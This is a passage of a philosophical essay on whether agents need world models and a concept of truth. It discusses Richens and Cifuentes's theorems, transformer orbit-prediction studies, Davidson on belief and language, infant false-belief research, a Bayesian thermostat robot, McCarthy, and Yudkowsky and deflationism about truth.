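Richens and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. A simplified version of the method estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices on goals of different depths. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deep goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions for any useful δ. The method worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

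Deeper goals reduced the error much more for experienced agents. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500. This makes sense, because more detailed questions don't give an agent knowledge it lacks.

However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. Recovering the probabilities from the agents' choices alone was an achievement, but the experiment shows only that the method can find a model in an agent known to have one. Trying the method on an agent whose designers had followed Brooks would be more interesting.

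### Coin-tossers and blind agents

The original theorem applies only to agents that never randomise and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some trade-offs.

An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide which arm to raise wins half the time, whatever the door does. Since the best possible agent wins every time at most, the coin-tossing agent always does at least half as well, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below 1/2 when agents can randomise. The bound on the error also gets looser, rising from about 0.10 to 0.18 for P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.

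Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 25 pushes, the original either-or goal covers more than 33 million possible sequences of results, while his goals have only two alternatives, such as the door opening three times in a row or failing to open once. If an optimal robot bets on the three openings, then P³ ≥ 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68. If it also prefers a single failure to four openings in a row, then P is at most about 0.72, so two choices are enough to place P within a range of about 0.04.

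The result about agents that can't see everything is stranger. By Cifuentes's theorem, a robot that does well enough at deep goals reveals the transition probabilities through its choices, even if every state looks exactly the same to it. This works because the goals concern the real states, whatever the robot sees. After it chooses which arm to raise, the robot can move at random and will eventually have pushed the door the required number of times, perhaps without ever knowing that it has achieved its goal.

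The theorem doesn't explain how such a robot could have learned the probabilities. The robot can't have learned anything from its observations, so its designers would have had to build the knowledge in, or a trainer would have had to tell it when it succeeded. Cifuentes says that if the goals concerned only what the robot observes, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the states behind its observations. He adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

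### Is the model in the agent?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but doesn't settle whether the agent uses that model or what the agent knows. This matters because a model the agent never used wouldn't count as one of its beliefs.

In an environment like the one in the experiment, an agent could be just a lookup table. With 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible outcomes, there are 2,000 transitions. For 25 attempts at each transition, k can be anything from 0 to 25, so the table needs 52,000 entries for the first moves, plus directions for getting from each state to every other. An engineer could fill in the first moves by trial and error, keeping whichever option had succeeded more often. The method would then recover good estimates of all 2,000 probabilities, although no entry stands for any of them. It seems more natural to say that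 we worked out a model from the table than that the table had one.

One way to tell the difference is to change what the agent has stored. If the robot at the sticky door stores the number 0.7 and relies on it, then changing the number to 0.4 should change several of its bets at once. It would switch arms at 4 instead of 7, and it might also start using another door on its way to the kitchen. If the robot uses a lookup table instead, changing one entry changes only one bet.

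Researchers run tests like this on neural networks. They alter the internal activity that seems to represent some state of the world and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. That is a good objection to using these tests to prove that every capable agent has a world model. It seems less of a problem if we want to know whether a particular agent uses one.

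A better argument that real agents don't use lookup tables is that the tables wouldn't fit in memory. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that can handle all of them has to work out its actions from something much smaller, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. The theorem gives this argument little support, though, because its proof uses only a small set of goals, and a table for that set might well fit.

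Even if the agent stores and uses a model, the theorem concerns its knowledge of what its actions lead to. In the original setting, the agent can't be mistaken about the current state because it always sees that state in full. Cifuentes allows appearances to mislead, but the optimal agent in his proof ignores them, so it doesn't have to work out the true state either.

### Models that are accurate where it pays

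A model can be useful for planning without being accurate about everything. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. It looks ahead using a learned model, which is trained to predict only the rewards, how promising a position is and which moves are worth considering. The training doesn't require the model to predict what the board will look like.

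In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues described a general principle behind models like this, which they called value equivalence. It is defined relative to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy and function in those sets, both give the same expected sum of the reward and the next state's value.

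Suppose a robot's action leads to the hall 70% of the time and to the kitchen otherwise, and both rooms are worth 10 points. A model that puts the chance of reaching the hall at 20% is badly wrong, but it still predicts the correct average of 10 points. If a second task is added in which the hall is worth 10 points and the kitchen nothing, the true average for that task is 7 points but the model predicts 2, so it is no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues showed that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which the either-or goals provide enough different tasks to reveal a wrong probability.

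An agent with a narrower range of tasks can get by with a narrower model. In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was not good at evaluating policies unlike those in its training, and that this limited how much planning could improve MuZero's play.

Something similar happens in networks that learn only to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Each network's preferred move was legal at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained one network further to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. When learning new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Networks that kept track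 of the board better also did better at new tasks that depended on it, such as judging which colour had more tiles.

### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately without those laws, because he had found that orbits are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, and his laws also applied to many things besides orbits.

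Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (where 1 means no error). Then they gave it a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, with 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training examples. The network did badly, though the task should have been easy if it had been relying on something like Newton's laws.

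The researchers trained it further on the strength of the force, using 10,000 solar systems, and then searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems. Each search produced a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, which leaves out the distance between the planet and the sun. For comparison, they trained another model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the search produced Newton's law every time.

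This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues. The network had no actions to choose and no goals beyond predicting positions. By their definition, a world model predicts the next state, and this network predicted where each planet would be next. To count a network as having learned a world model, Vafa and colleagues also require it to draw on the same underlying state when it learns new tasks from a few examples.

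Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the encoding used by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. An untrained network treats neighbouring symbols as no more related than any other pair, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that points on a circular orbit appeared in the trained network's internal code as a few fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

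Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, using simpler data with one planet per sun. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. But a network given the last 100 positions still didn't become fully Newtonian. The researchers examined it with linear probes, which test how well a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches some quantity. The probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). In a network given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

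It isn't surprising that a short memory favours Newton. If the last two positions are r₁ and r₂ and the time between them is Δt, the next position is approximately

r₃ ≈ r₂ + (r₂ − r₁) + aΔt²,

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms just continue the planet's last step, so the only thing left to work out is a. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve, which also makes it less sensitive to an error in any single position.

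Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that probes only show that a network contains some information, not that it uses it. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike any in its training. If a second star passed nearby, for example, the planet would leave its ellipse and Kepler's rule would no longer help, but Newton's law would still apply, with one more force to add.

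For a single planet and its sun, however, the ellipse is exact. Liu and colleagues found that the networks with longer memories also made better long-range predictions. So a network that had to predict only these orbits would not become more accurate by using Newton's laws instead.

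## Can an agent hold beliefs and correct its mistakes without a concept of truth?

Training makes a network that predicts orbits more accurate, presumably without giving it any concept of being wrong. Donald Davidson would have denied that such a network has beliefs. In "Rational Animals", a 1982 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001), he argues that belief requires the concept of belief, and that this concept requires language. The essay is mostly about dogs, but Davidson says he wants to know what makes an animal, "or anything else", capable of thought. If he is right, an agent without a concept of truth may adjust its internal states, but it has no beliefs to correct.

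### The dog under the oak

Davidson starts with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands barking up the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to say what would show that the dog believed one and not the other. It is also unclear whether the dog can believe that anything is a tree without believing that trees grow, need water, can burn and so on. One belief therefore requires many others, and Davidson thinks that only creatures with language behave in complex enough ways to justify attributing so many.

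Davidson admits that his arguments show only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language, and that we often have no better way to explain what dogs do than by their beliefs and desires. But an explanation can be useful and still wrong. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson instead attributes this desire to the people who built the missile. That explains why the missile chases aeroplanes, but it explains less well why the missile has just turned left. Its builders had no beliefs about where this particular aeroplane was, but something inside the missile registered the aeroplane's position.

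### Surprise

His main argument is more ambitious. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Any creature with beliefs can be surprised.
2. A creature that is surprised comes to believe that one of its earlier beliefs was false.
3. It can't believe this without the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief is to grasp that a belief can be true or false depending on how things are, and so to have the concept of objective truth.
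5. Only creatures that communicate in language can have that concept.

Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson distinguishes being surprised by this from being startled and from merely ceasing to believe the coin is there. To be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He then has a belief about a belief, so Davidson thinks surprise requires the concept of belief.

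The first step seems weak. Anyone who has a belief about a coin might change their mind about it, but Davidson himself says this is not enough for surprise. He claims, with little argument, that nobody could have the many beliefs that any single belief requires without sometimes being surprised in the full sense. A creature might drop a belief whenever the evidence goes against it and adopt a better one, without ever comparing the two. This looks like a counterexample, unless we have already decided that what the creature dropped was not a belief.

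Davidson argues that language is enough for the concept of objective truth. Two people who disagree must be thinking about the same thing, so people who can talk to each other have the idea of a world that they can be right or wrong about. The last step of his argument is that language is the only way to get this concept, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this", and offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, which would require a second bearing from another place. Davidson suggests that two creatures who respond to the same object, and talk to each other about it, similarly give each other the idea of an objective world.

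In the analogy, however, a person who can move can take both bearings alone. A robot can also look twice or compare two sensors, so it isn't obvious why the second point of view has to belong to someone else. Roskies raises two more problems in *Davidson on Believers*. Creatures can respond together to an object without speaking, and another creature can help me get the idea of an external world only if I already take that creature to be part of one.

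The philosopher Donald Weiss proposed a case that tests both halves of the argument. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and, like Yudkowsky's isolated AI, has nobody to talk to. He has learned to soften metals in a fire and hammer them. One day he finds a shiny metal that stays hard. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and softens the metal. Davidson agrees that *if* Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. But then Arthur has the concept of belief without language, and the argument's fifth step is false. Davidson can avoid this only by denying that Arthur is surprised, even though he appears to be.

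### Infants and screens

Real infants provide similar cases. Roskies describes an experiment by Karen Wynn, published in 1992, in which five-month-olds saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes also look longer at outcomes that conflict with what they have seen. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language, and that these infants grasp, in a weak sense, that the world can differ from how they take it to be.

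The infants' longer looking may not show that they were surprised, and Davidson could say they were just startled. To look longer, an infant only has to compare what it expected with what it sees and react to the difference, which any system that computes prediction errors can do.

Even so, the experiment is a problem for his argument. If the infants were really surprised, they have the concept of belief without language. If they were only startled, they still expected two toys and changed their minds when they saw one, apparently without the concept of belief. Davidson would then have to say that the expectation was not a belief. He can say this, but the expectation does much of what a belief does, and the disagreement begins to look like one about the word "belief".

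Other philosophers have rejected the claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), finds it unconvincing. He takes the arguments about the oak tree more seriously, but thinks they still leave room for animals to have simple thoughts. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls Davidson's defence of his premises "overly compressed and unconvincing", and describes Roger Fellows's later arguments for them as no more persuasive.

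### Seeing without a theory of seeing

Tyler Burge traces the mistake to the common assumption that nobody can represent an objective world without also being able to represent what makes it objective. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge finds this assumption in Davidson and several other leading philosophers, and thinks it requires far too much of perceivers.

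Burge's own account relies on perceptual constancies. As a door swings open, the shape it casts on the retina changes from a rectangle to a narrow trapezium, but we still see a rectangular door. The visual system has determined the door's shape from a pattern of light that many other objects could have caused. It can also get this wrong. An Ames room, for example, looks rectangular from one spot although its walls are slanted. So vision represents things outside the perceiver, and can be accurate or inaccurate about them.

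In Burge's view, the visual system automatically follows certain principles but doesn't represent them, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. The perceiver doesn't need to know these principles or have a concept of objectivity. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that this is why perception can be so widespread among animals.

The reviewer finds this criticism devastating but thinks that Burge is sometimes unfair to Davidson. Burge says that Davidson requires perceivers to converse, but Davidson describes the basic triangle between two creatures and an object as coming before language. Burge's conclusion also does not by itself contradict Davidson's. Burge holds that perception doesn't have the structure of a proposition, and Davidson never denied that a creature without beliefs could tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience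 and apply what it learned to new cases. He thought that none of this, however successful, showed that the creature grasped the contrast between what it believed and what was so.

Burge establishes that a state can be right or wrong about the world even if its owner has no concept of being right or wrong. This removes one reason to expect belief to require such a concept. If beliefs are just representations that guide action, a cat that jumps a gap because it sees the gap as narrow enough has something very close to a belief.

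### Knowing that Molly thinks it is raining

Perhaps an agent needs a concept of truth once it has to deal with others' beliefs. Suppose Tom thinks it isn't raining, but is aware that Molly thinks it is. One of them must be wrong. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, asks whether Tom has to understand this.

Davidson would say that an agent does need a concept of truth. Butterfill contrasts him with Daniel Dennett, who thinks the point of being aware of other people's beliefs is to coordinate with them. If Tom wants to know whether Molly will bring an umbrella, he needs to know what she believes about the weather. It makes no difference which of them is right, because Molly will act on her own belief.

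Butterfill thinks that Davidson and Dennett are describing two different abilities, which he calls interpreting and mindreading. He explains the difference with maps. Someone might be able to use a map of Bielefeld to get anywhere in the city, and to tell a good map from a bad one, but have no idea why maps work. We might explain to her that the map works because it represents Bielefeld. But if she understands "represents Bielefeld" to mean only that following the map normally gets people where they want to be there, she will take us to be saying that the map gets her where she wants to be because it gets people where they want to be.

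A mindreader has the same attitude to beliefs. He knows how people acquire them, what they lead people to do, and under what conditions the resulting actions normally succeed. (This is much like Whyte's definition of truth conditions, but it describes how someone thinks and isn't a theory of truth.) He can predict that Molly will take an umbrella, but he can't explain *why* she should take one instead of, say, calling a taxi. An interpreter can explain this, because he sees that Molly wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep her dry, so her belief gives her a reason to take it.

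Butterfill's conclusion holds only if pragmatists are wrong that truth is nothing more than this kind of success. On their view, the mindreader does understand truth. Otherwise, he can keep track of beliefs that conflict with his own without understanding what it is for any of them to be false. A household robot could do the same with two entries in its memory, one for where the milk is and one for where the owner will look for it.

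### What children's mistakes show

This makes it harder to say what false-belief tasks measure. A child who passes the Sally-Anne task has kept Sally's belief about the marble separate from the facts, which a mindreader could also do.

Still, the results matter for Davidson. Most children fail such tasks until they are about four, and Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) describe findings from the spoken versions as highly replicable. Yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". Roskies argues that if having the concept of belief means being able to pass these tests, young children have beliefs without having that concept.

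Some psychologists reply that the tests are too hard, because they require children to follow a story and to resist pointing at the real location. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone who hadn't seen a toy being moved reached for its new location. Roskies points out that this wouldn't save Davidson's view, because if infants that young understand false beliefs, the concept doesn't depend on language.

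However, the evidence from infants has become much weaker. One of the best-known studies, from 2007, found that two-year-olds look in advance at the place where a person with a false belief will reach. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, repeated the study as closely as they could with 160 children. Only about half of the children looked at the right place, so there was no sign that they were predicting the action at all. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, and that the 2007 study no longer counts as evidence that they do.

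Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) also failed to find that 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, although they did confirm that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's *ignorance*. Even the finding about ignorance is uncertain, because Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers and 703 adults in many laboratories and found it only in adults. Adults' eye movements depended on whether the person they were watching knew where something was, but toddlers' didn't, possibly because the task didn't bring out what toddlers know.

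There is some evidence on the other side. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers saw a person who wanted one of two toys in separate boxes. The toys changed places while this person was away, and two helpers then each opened a box for the person. Which helper the toddlers preferred depended on whether the helpers had seen the switch.

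It would be risky to base an argument on what infants understand about false beliefs. Three-year-olds don't refute Davidson either, because they can talk, and he could say that they have the concept of belief but can't yet use it in a difficult test. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that toddlers first learn to respond appropriately to a misinformed person they are dealing with, and only at preschool age understand that beliefs can misrepresent the world. If so, children can for a time respond appropriately to other people's mistakes without having the idea of a mistaken belief.

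### A robot with a jammed thermometer

For machines, we can look directly at what correcting a mistake requires. Suppose a robot controls the heating in one room. It considers four possibilities, since the room may start warm or cold and the thermometer may work or be jammed. A working thermometer is right 98% of the time, and a jammed one always reads "cold". The robot begins with a 20% probability that the room is cold and, independently, a 5% probability that the thermometer is jammed. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% to a warm room with a working thermometer.

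The thermometer reads "cold". The robot applies Bayes's rule to each possibility:

- Warm room, working thermometer: 0.76 × 0.02 = 0.0152
- Warm room, jammed thermometer: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04
- Cold room, working thermometer: 0.19 × 0.98 = 0.1862
- Cold room, jammed thermometer: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

After rescaling these figures, the robot is 78% confident that the room is cold. Its estimate of the probability that its thermometer is jammed has also risen, from 5% to 20%, because a jammed thermometer was more likely than a working one to read "cold".

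The robot then runs the heater for an hour, which it assumes will always make the room warm. The thermometer still reads "cold". A working thermometer would do this only 2% of the time, so the robot multiplies again and gets the last column of this table:

| Room at the start | Thermometer | Before any reading | After the first "cold" | After the second "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Working | 76% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
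| Warm | Jammed | 4% | 15.9% | 74.0% |
| Cold | Working | 19% | 74.1% | 6.9% |
| Cold | Jammed | 1% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

It is now about 93% sure that the thermometer is jammed. The probability that the room was cold to begin with has fallen from 78% to 25%.

If the room was warm all along, the robot has corrected its mistake and found the cause. Yet it represents only the room and the thermometer, and none of the four possibilities is about what it believes. In Davidson's terms, it has changed its mind without being surprised. He would presumably say that the 78% was never a belief, but it represented the room very inaccurately, and the robot turned on the heater because of it.

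The robot can only correct mistakes that its four possibilities allow for. Suppose the heater is broken, the room is still cold and the thermometer was right both times. The robot will do the same calculation and become 93% sure that a working thermometer is jammed. Its designer could add the possibility of a broken heater, but Bayes's rule can't, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has.

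### The engineer's concept and the robot's

The designer who adds that possibility has noticed that the robot's belief about the thermometer is false. McCarthy thought that engineers need the correspondence theory for this kind of debugging. In his 1983 note, he asks, for example, whether the true sentences in a part of the robot's memory marked "BELIEFS" should count as things it knows. He presents this as a question for the robot's builders, who can compare its memory with the house, and the robot itself may have no way to ask it.

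McCarthy was willing to say that a simple thermostat has just two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold, and he added that it doesn't have to know it is a thermostat. If someone puts a lamp under it, an engineer can say that it falsely believes the room is too hot. The engineer can then correct the belief by moving the lamp, and only the engineer needs the concept of a false belief.

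The designer's ideas can still affect what an agent does. In *The Influence of Epistemology on the Design of Artificial Agents* (2003), Lee and Lacey built agents whose control programs drew on two sharply contrasting philosophical positions. The agents had the same tasks and goals but behaved in markedly different ways, which Lee and Lacey attribute to how each handled belief and knowledge. This gives designers a reason to think about epistemology, but it isn't evidence that the agents had to think about it too.

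In *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* (1999), McCarthy says that robot designers have to keep in mind the relation between reality and appearance, by which he means the information that comes through a robot's sensors. He thinks a robot also has to be aware of this relation itself if it reasons about how it acquires information, so that it won't "always believe what it sees with its own eyes". A chess program that receives typed moves can ignore the distinction because the moves fully determine the position, but a robot that plays on a real board has to work out the position from how the pieces look to its camera.

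The heating robot already makes this distinction for its thermometer, since it allows for a reading of "cold" in a warm room, but a reading isn't a belief. The robot comes closer to thinking about its own beliefs if it has to decide whether a further check is worthwhile. Suppose that heating a warm room wastes ten pence, and that after the first "cold" the robot could fetch a second, always accurate thermometer for one penny. If it heats the room without checking, the expected waste is 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 pence, which is more than the check costs, so it should check. To work this out, it has to predict what it would do after each possible reading, which seems to involve predicting what it would then believe. A robot with a fixed rule to check after every first "cold" would do equally well here without predicting anything. So McCarthy's "must" applies only to robots that work out for themselves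 when to look again.

His robot policeman goes further, because it has to doubt whether what it remembers seeing really happened. It treats its memory as a source that can be wrong, much as the heating robot treats its thermometer. The policeman is tracking belief and fact separately, which it clearly needs to do if its testimony is going to send people to prison. It could still do this with one routine for its memory and another for its radar, without any general idea of a belief being false.

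McCarthy also wanted robots to believe that the world exists independently of them. He observed that the limited robots of his day couldn't believe this because their languages couldn't express claims about the world in general, and he thought this restricted what they could learn or be told. The heating robot has the same limitation. If its owner told it that the thermometer was jammed, it could act on this. But if the owner told it that several things it had learned about the house were false, without saying which, it couldn't represent that claim.

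## What can an agent do with a general concept of truth that it cannot do without one?

A robot has to think about its beliefs in general to understand that some things it has learned are false when it doesn't know which ones. Yudkowsky asks whether an abstract concept of truth would further help an AI that nobody ever talks to and that already corrects its mistakes one at a time. He thinks the ability to think about its beliefs in general would be useful even to this AI.

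### Maps, airports and chairs

*The Useful Idea of Truth* begins with the case against needing a concept of truth. Instead of "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true", we could say "Jane believes the sky is blue, and the sky is blue" without losing anything. Likewise, an AI that sees the night sky can represent that its memory assigned a high probability to its being day, and that it was night. Tarski's schema allows the same replacement for any particular belief, so it may seem that we could do without the word "true".

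The replacement fails when there is no particular belief to state. Yudkowsky gives three examples:

- In general, people who follow an accurate map of a city reach the airport on time more often than people who follow a bad one.
- In general, a map will be accurate only if someone has gone out and looked at the city. Nobody can draw one by sitting in the living room with closed eyes.
- In general, true beliefs are more likely than false ones to make correct predictions. So an agent that becomes more confident in hypotheses that predict well should gradually get a truer model of the world.

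To remove "accurate" from the first example, we would have to describe what is on the map and what the city is like, but the example isn't about any particular map or city.

Yudkowsky concludes that a general concept of truth is for thinking about methods of forming beliefs. A cat can sit on a chair without a concept of sitting, but someone who wants to design a better chair has to think about sitting in general. Similarly, animals revised their beliefs long before there were words, but an agent that wants to improve how it forms beliefs has to think about truth in general.

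This limits the argument to agents that choose their own methods. A commenter on the post remarked that people who build self-driving cars obviously give them sensors. The builders have then applied the rule about looking, so the car can follow it without representing it. The car would need to represent the rule only if it had to decide, for instance, whether to trust an old map or survey the streets again.

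### Can the agent generalise without the word?

Another commenter objected that we could rewrite even the general rules. Let the variable p stand for a whole sentence. The first rule then becomes roughly: if a map contains the claim "p" if and only if p, following it is more likely to get you to the airport. (This asks too much, since such a map would have to include every fact about the city. It would be enough that, for every p, if the map contains the claim "p", then p.)

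Yudkowsky replied that anyone who generalises in this way about claims and their contents is already using the idea of truth, whether or not they name it. This seems right, because an AI that used sentence variables would still have the concept, in a different notation.

The same thing happens with his third rule when we put it in terms of probability. Suppose the AI thinks day and night equally likely and has a sensor that distinguishes them correctly 90% of the time. If it is night, there is a 90% chance that the AI's credence in night will rise to 90%, and a 10% chance that it will fall to 10%. On average it will be

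0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If it is day, the AI's credence in day will also rise from 50% to 82% on average. Neither of these statements mentions truth, but together they imply that the AI can expect its credence in whichever hypothesis is true to rise. Mathematicians can prove that, for any hypothesis h, an agent that knows how reliable its evidence is can expect its credence in h not to fall if h is the case. They usually treat h as a set of possible worlds and write ω ∈ h to mean that the actual world, ω, is in that set, which is to say that h is true.

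### Everything in the manual

Another commenter in the discussion complained that Yudkowsky hadn't defended the correspondence theory. The commenter said that such a theory has to explain how beliefs or words connect with reality, and that Yudkowsky's argument only shows that "true" is useful for talking about claims. Deflationists agree that it is useful for this, and think there is little more to say about truth.

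The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates the deflationist view with Jones, who thinks Smith is infallible. Jones believes that if Smith says birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and likewise for anything else Smith might say. We would like to sum this up as "for all p, if Smith says that p, then p", but ordinary English has no pronoun that can stand in for a whole sentence this way. It does have pronouns for things, and a claim is a thing we can talk about, so we say "everything Smith says is true". The schema then lets us infer each claim from the statement that it is true.

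Suppose a robot has a manual it hasn't read. "Everything in the manual is true" stands for an endless list of claims: if the manual contains the sentence "the fuse is under the seat", then the fuse is under the seat; if it contains "the fuse is behind the lamp", then the fuse is behind the lamp; and so on. The robot can believe all these claims at once without knowing which sentences the manual contains.

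W. V. O. Quine gave the first fully developed version of deflationism. He held that "true" lets us affirm infinitely many sentences that we can pick out only by talking about the sentences themselves. Paul Horwich, who applies the schema to propositions instead of sentences, holds that the concept of truth "exists solely for the sake of a certain logical need". He allows that truth is a property but denies that it has an underlying nature. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of political history, and the earth goes round the sun because of physics. Deflationists see no reason to expect a further explanation of what makes both claims true.

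An engineer could give a robot this notion of truth fairly easily. If sentence 17 of the manual is "the fuse is under the seat", one rule would let the robot infer from "sentence 17 of the manual is true" that the fuse is under the seat, and another would let it make the reverse inference. The robot would also need a way to refer to sentences and generalise about them, but not a theory of how words refer to things.

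### How far does the schema go?

Suppose a map contains three claims: the bridge is open, the left fork after it leads to the airport, and there are no roadworks on the way. A driver who follows the map arrives on time 95% of the time if all three claims are true, and 40% of the time otherwise. By the schema, all three are true exactly when the bridge is open, the left fork leads to the airport, and there are no roadworks. So we can state Yudkowsky's rule for this map without mentioning truth.

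Without the word "true", saying that at least 18 of a map's 20 claims are true would require listing all 190 + 20 + 1 = 211 ways that could happen. A map of another city would need its own list. One commenter suggested that an isolated AI would benefit from the concept because it could store information about its maps more compactly. That is correct but understates the benefit, because Yudkowsky's rule also covers maps that nobody has drawn yet, and no memory could hold the whole list. Still, a notion of truth governed only by the schema is enough to express the rule.

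The schema is also enough for the AI to learn the rule from experience, since it specifies what to check for each claim and the rest takes only ordinary statistics. After each trip, the AI could check the map's claims against what it found, record how many were true, and note whether it arrived on time. If it did better with the more accurate maps in fifty cities, it could expect the same in the next one.

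Proving a general rule can require more than the schema. Suppose the AI infers A from sentences of the form "A and B", and wants to show that this will never lead it from truth to falsehood. For any particular pair of sentences, the schema is enough. If "the bridge is open and the road is clear" is true, then the bridge is open and the road is clear, so the bridge is open, and so "the bridge is open" is true. The AI could repeat this for any other pair, but it could not prove the claim about all pairs this way, because a proof can use only finitely many instances of the schema.

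Anil Gupta raised this problem for Horwich, who answered, roughly, that someone ready to accept every instance is entitled to accept the generalisation. Another solution is to add Tarski's rule that a sentence of the form "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, which covers every pair of sentences at once. To check its own reasoning, an AI therefore needs somewhat more logic than the bare schema provides, but it doesn't need an account of what connects the word "bridge" with bridges.

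### Would predicting well be enough?

Several commenters wanted to replace truth with usefulness. One argued that reality is only a very good model that we use to predict our experiences. Another thought that dividing beliefs into true and false was too crude, since beliefs are more or less useful for many different purposes. He added that an agent can sometimes skip predictions and rely on a rule of the form "if A, do X".

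On this view, the AI could replace "accurate maps get you to the airport more often" with "maps that have worked before tend to work again". This is fine for an agent that always makes the same journey, but a map that fifty people have used to reach the airport may still show the hospital in the wrong place. To decide whether to rely on the map for the hospital, the AI has to consider whether that part of the map is right, which the map's past success doesn't settle.

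An agent that judged its methods only by how often its predictions came true would have a reason to stay in the living room with its eyes closed, because it could predict darkness and be right every time. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent with its delusion box is much like this. The instrumentalist can answer that a good method should also predict what the agent *would* see if it went out. That standard is much better, but it requires the agent to care about how things are where it isn't looking, so it is already close to a standard of truth.

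Yudkowsky's example is a photon that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents it from ever affecting us again. We can't observe whether it still exists. But if we were thinking of sending colonists that far, we would want to know whether things continue to exist out there. An instrumentalist can prefer the model in which they do, because it is simpler. One commenter used a similar method to decide whether people will exist after his death, and found that it gave the right answers for the wrong reasons, because he cared whether there would be people, not whether there would be people in his model.

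### Does truth explain success?

If the concept of truth is only a device for generalising, it should not explain anything. But it seems natural to say that people often get what they want *because* many of their beliefs are true. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that we need truth to explain how the beliefs we express in language contribute to our success.

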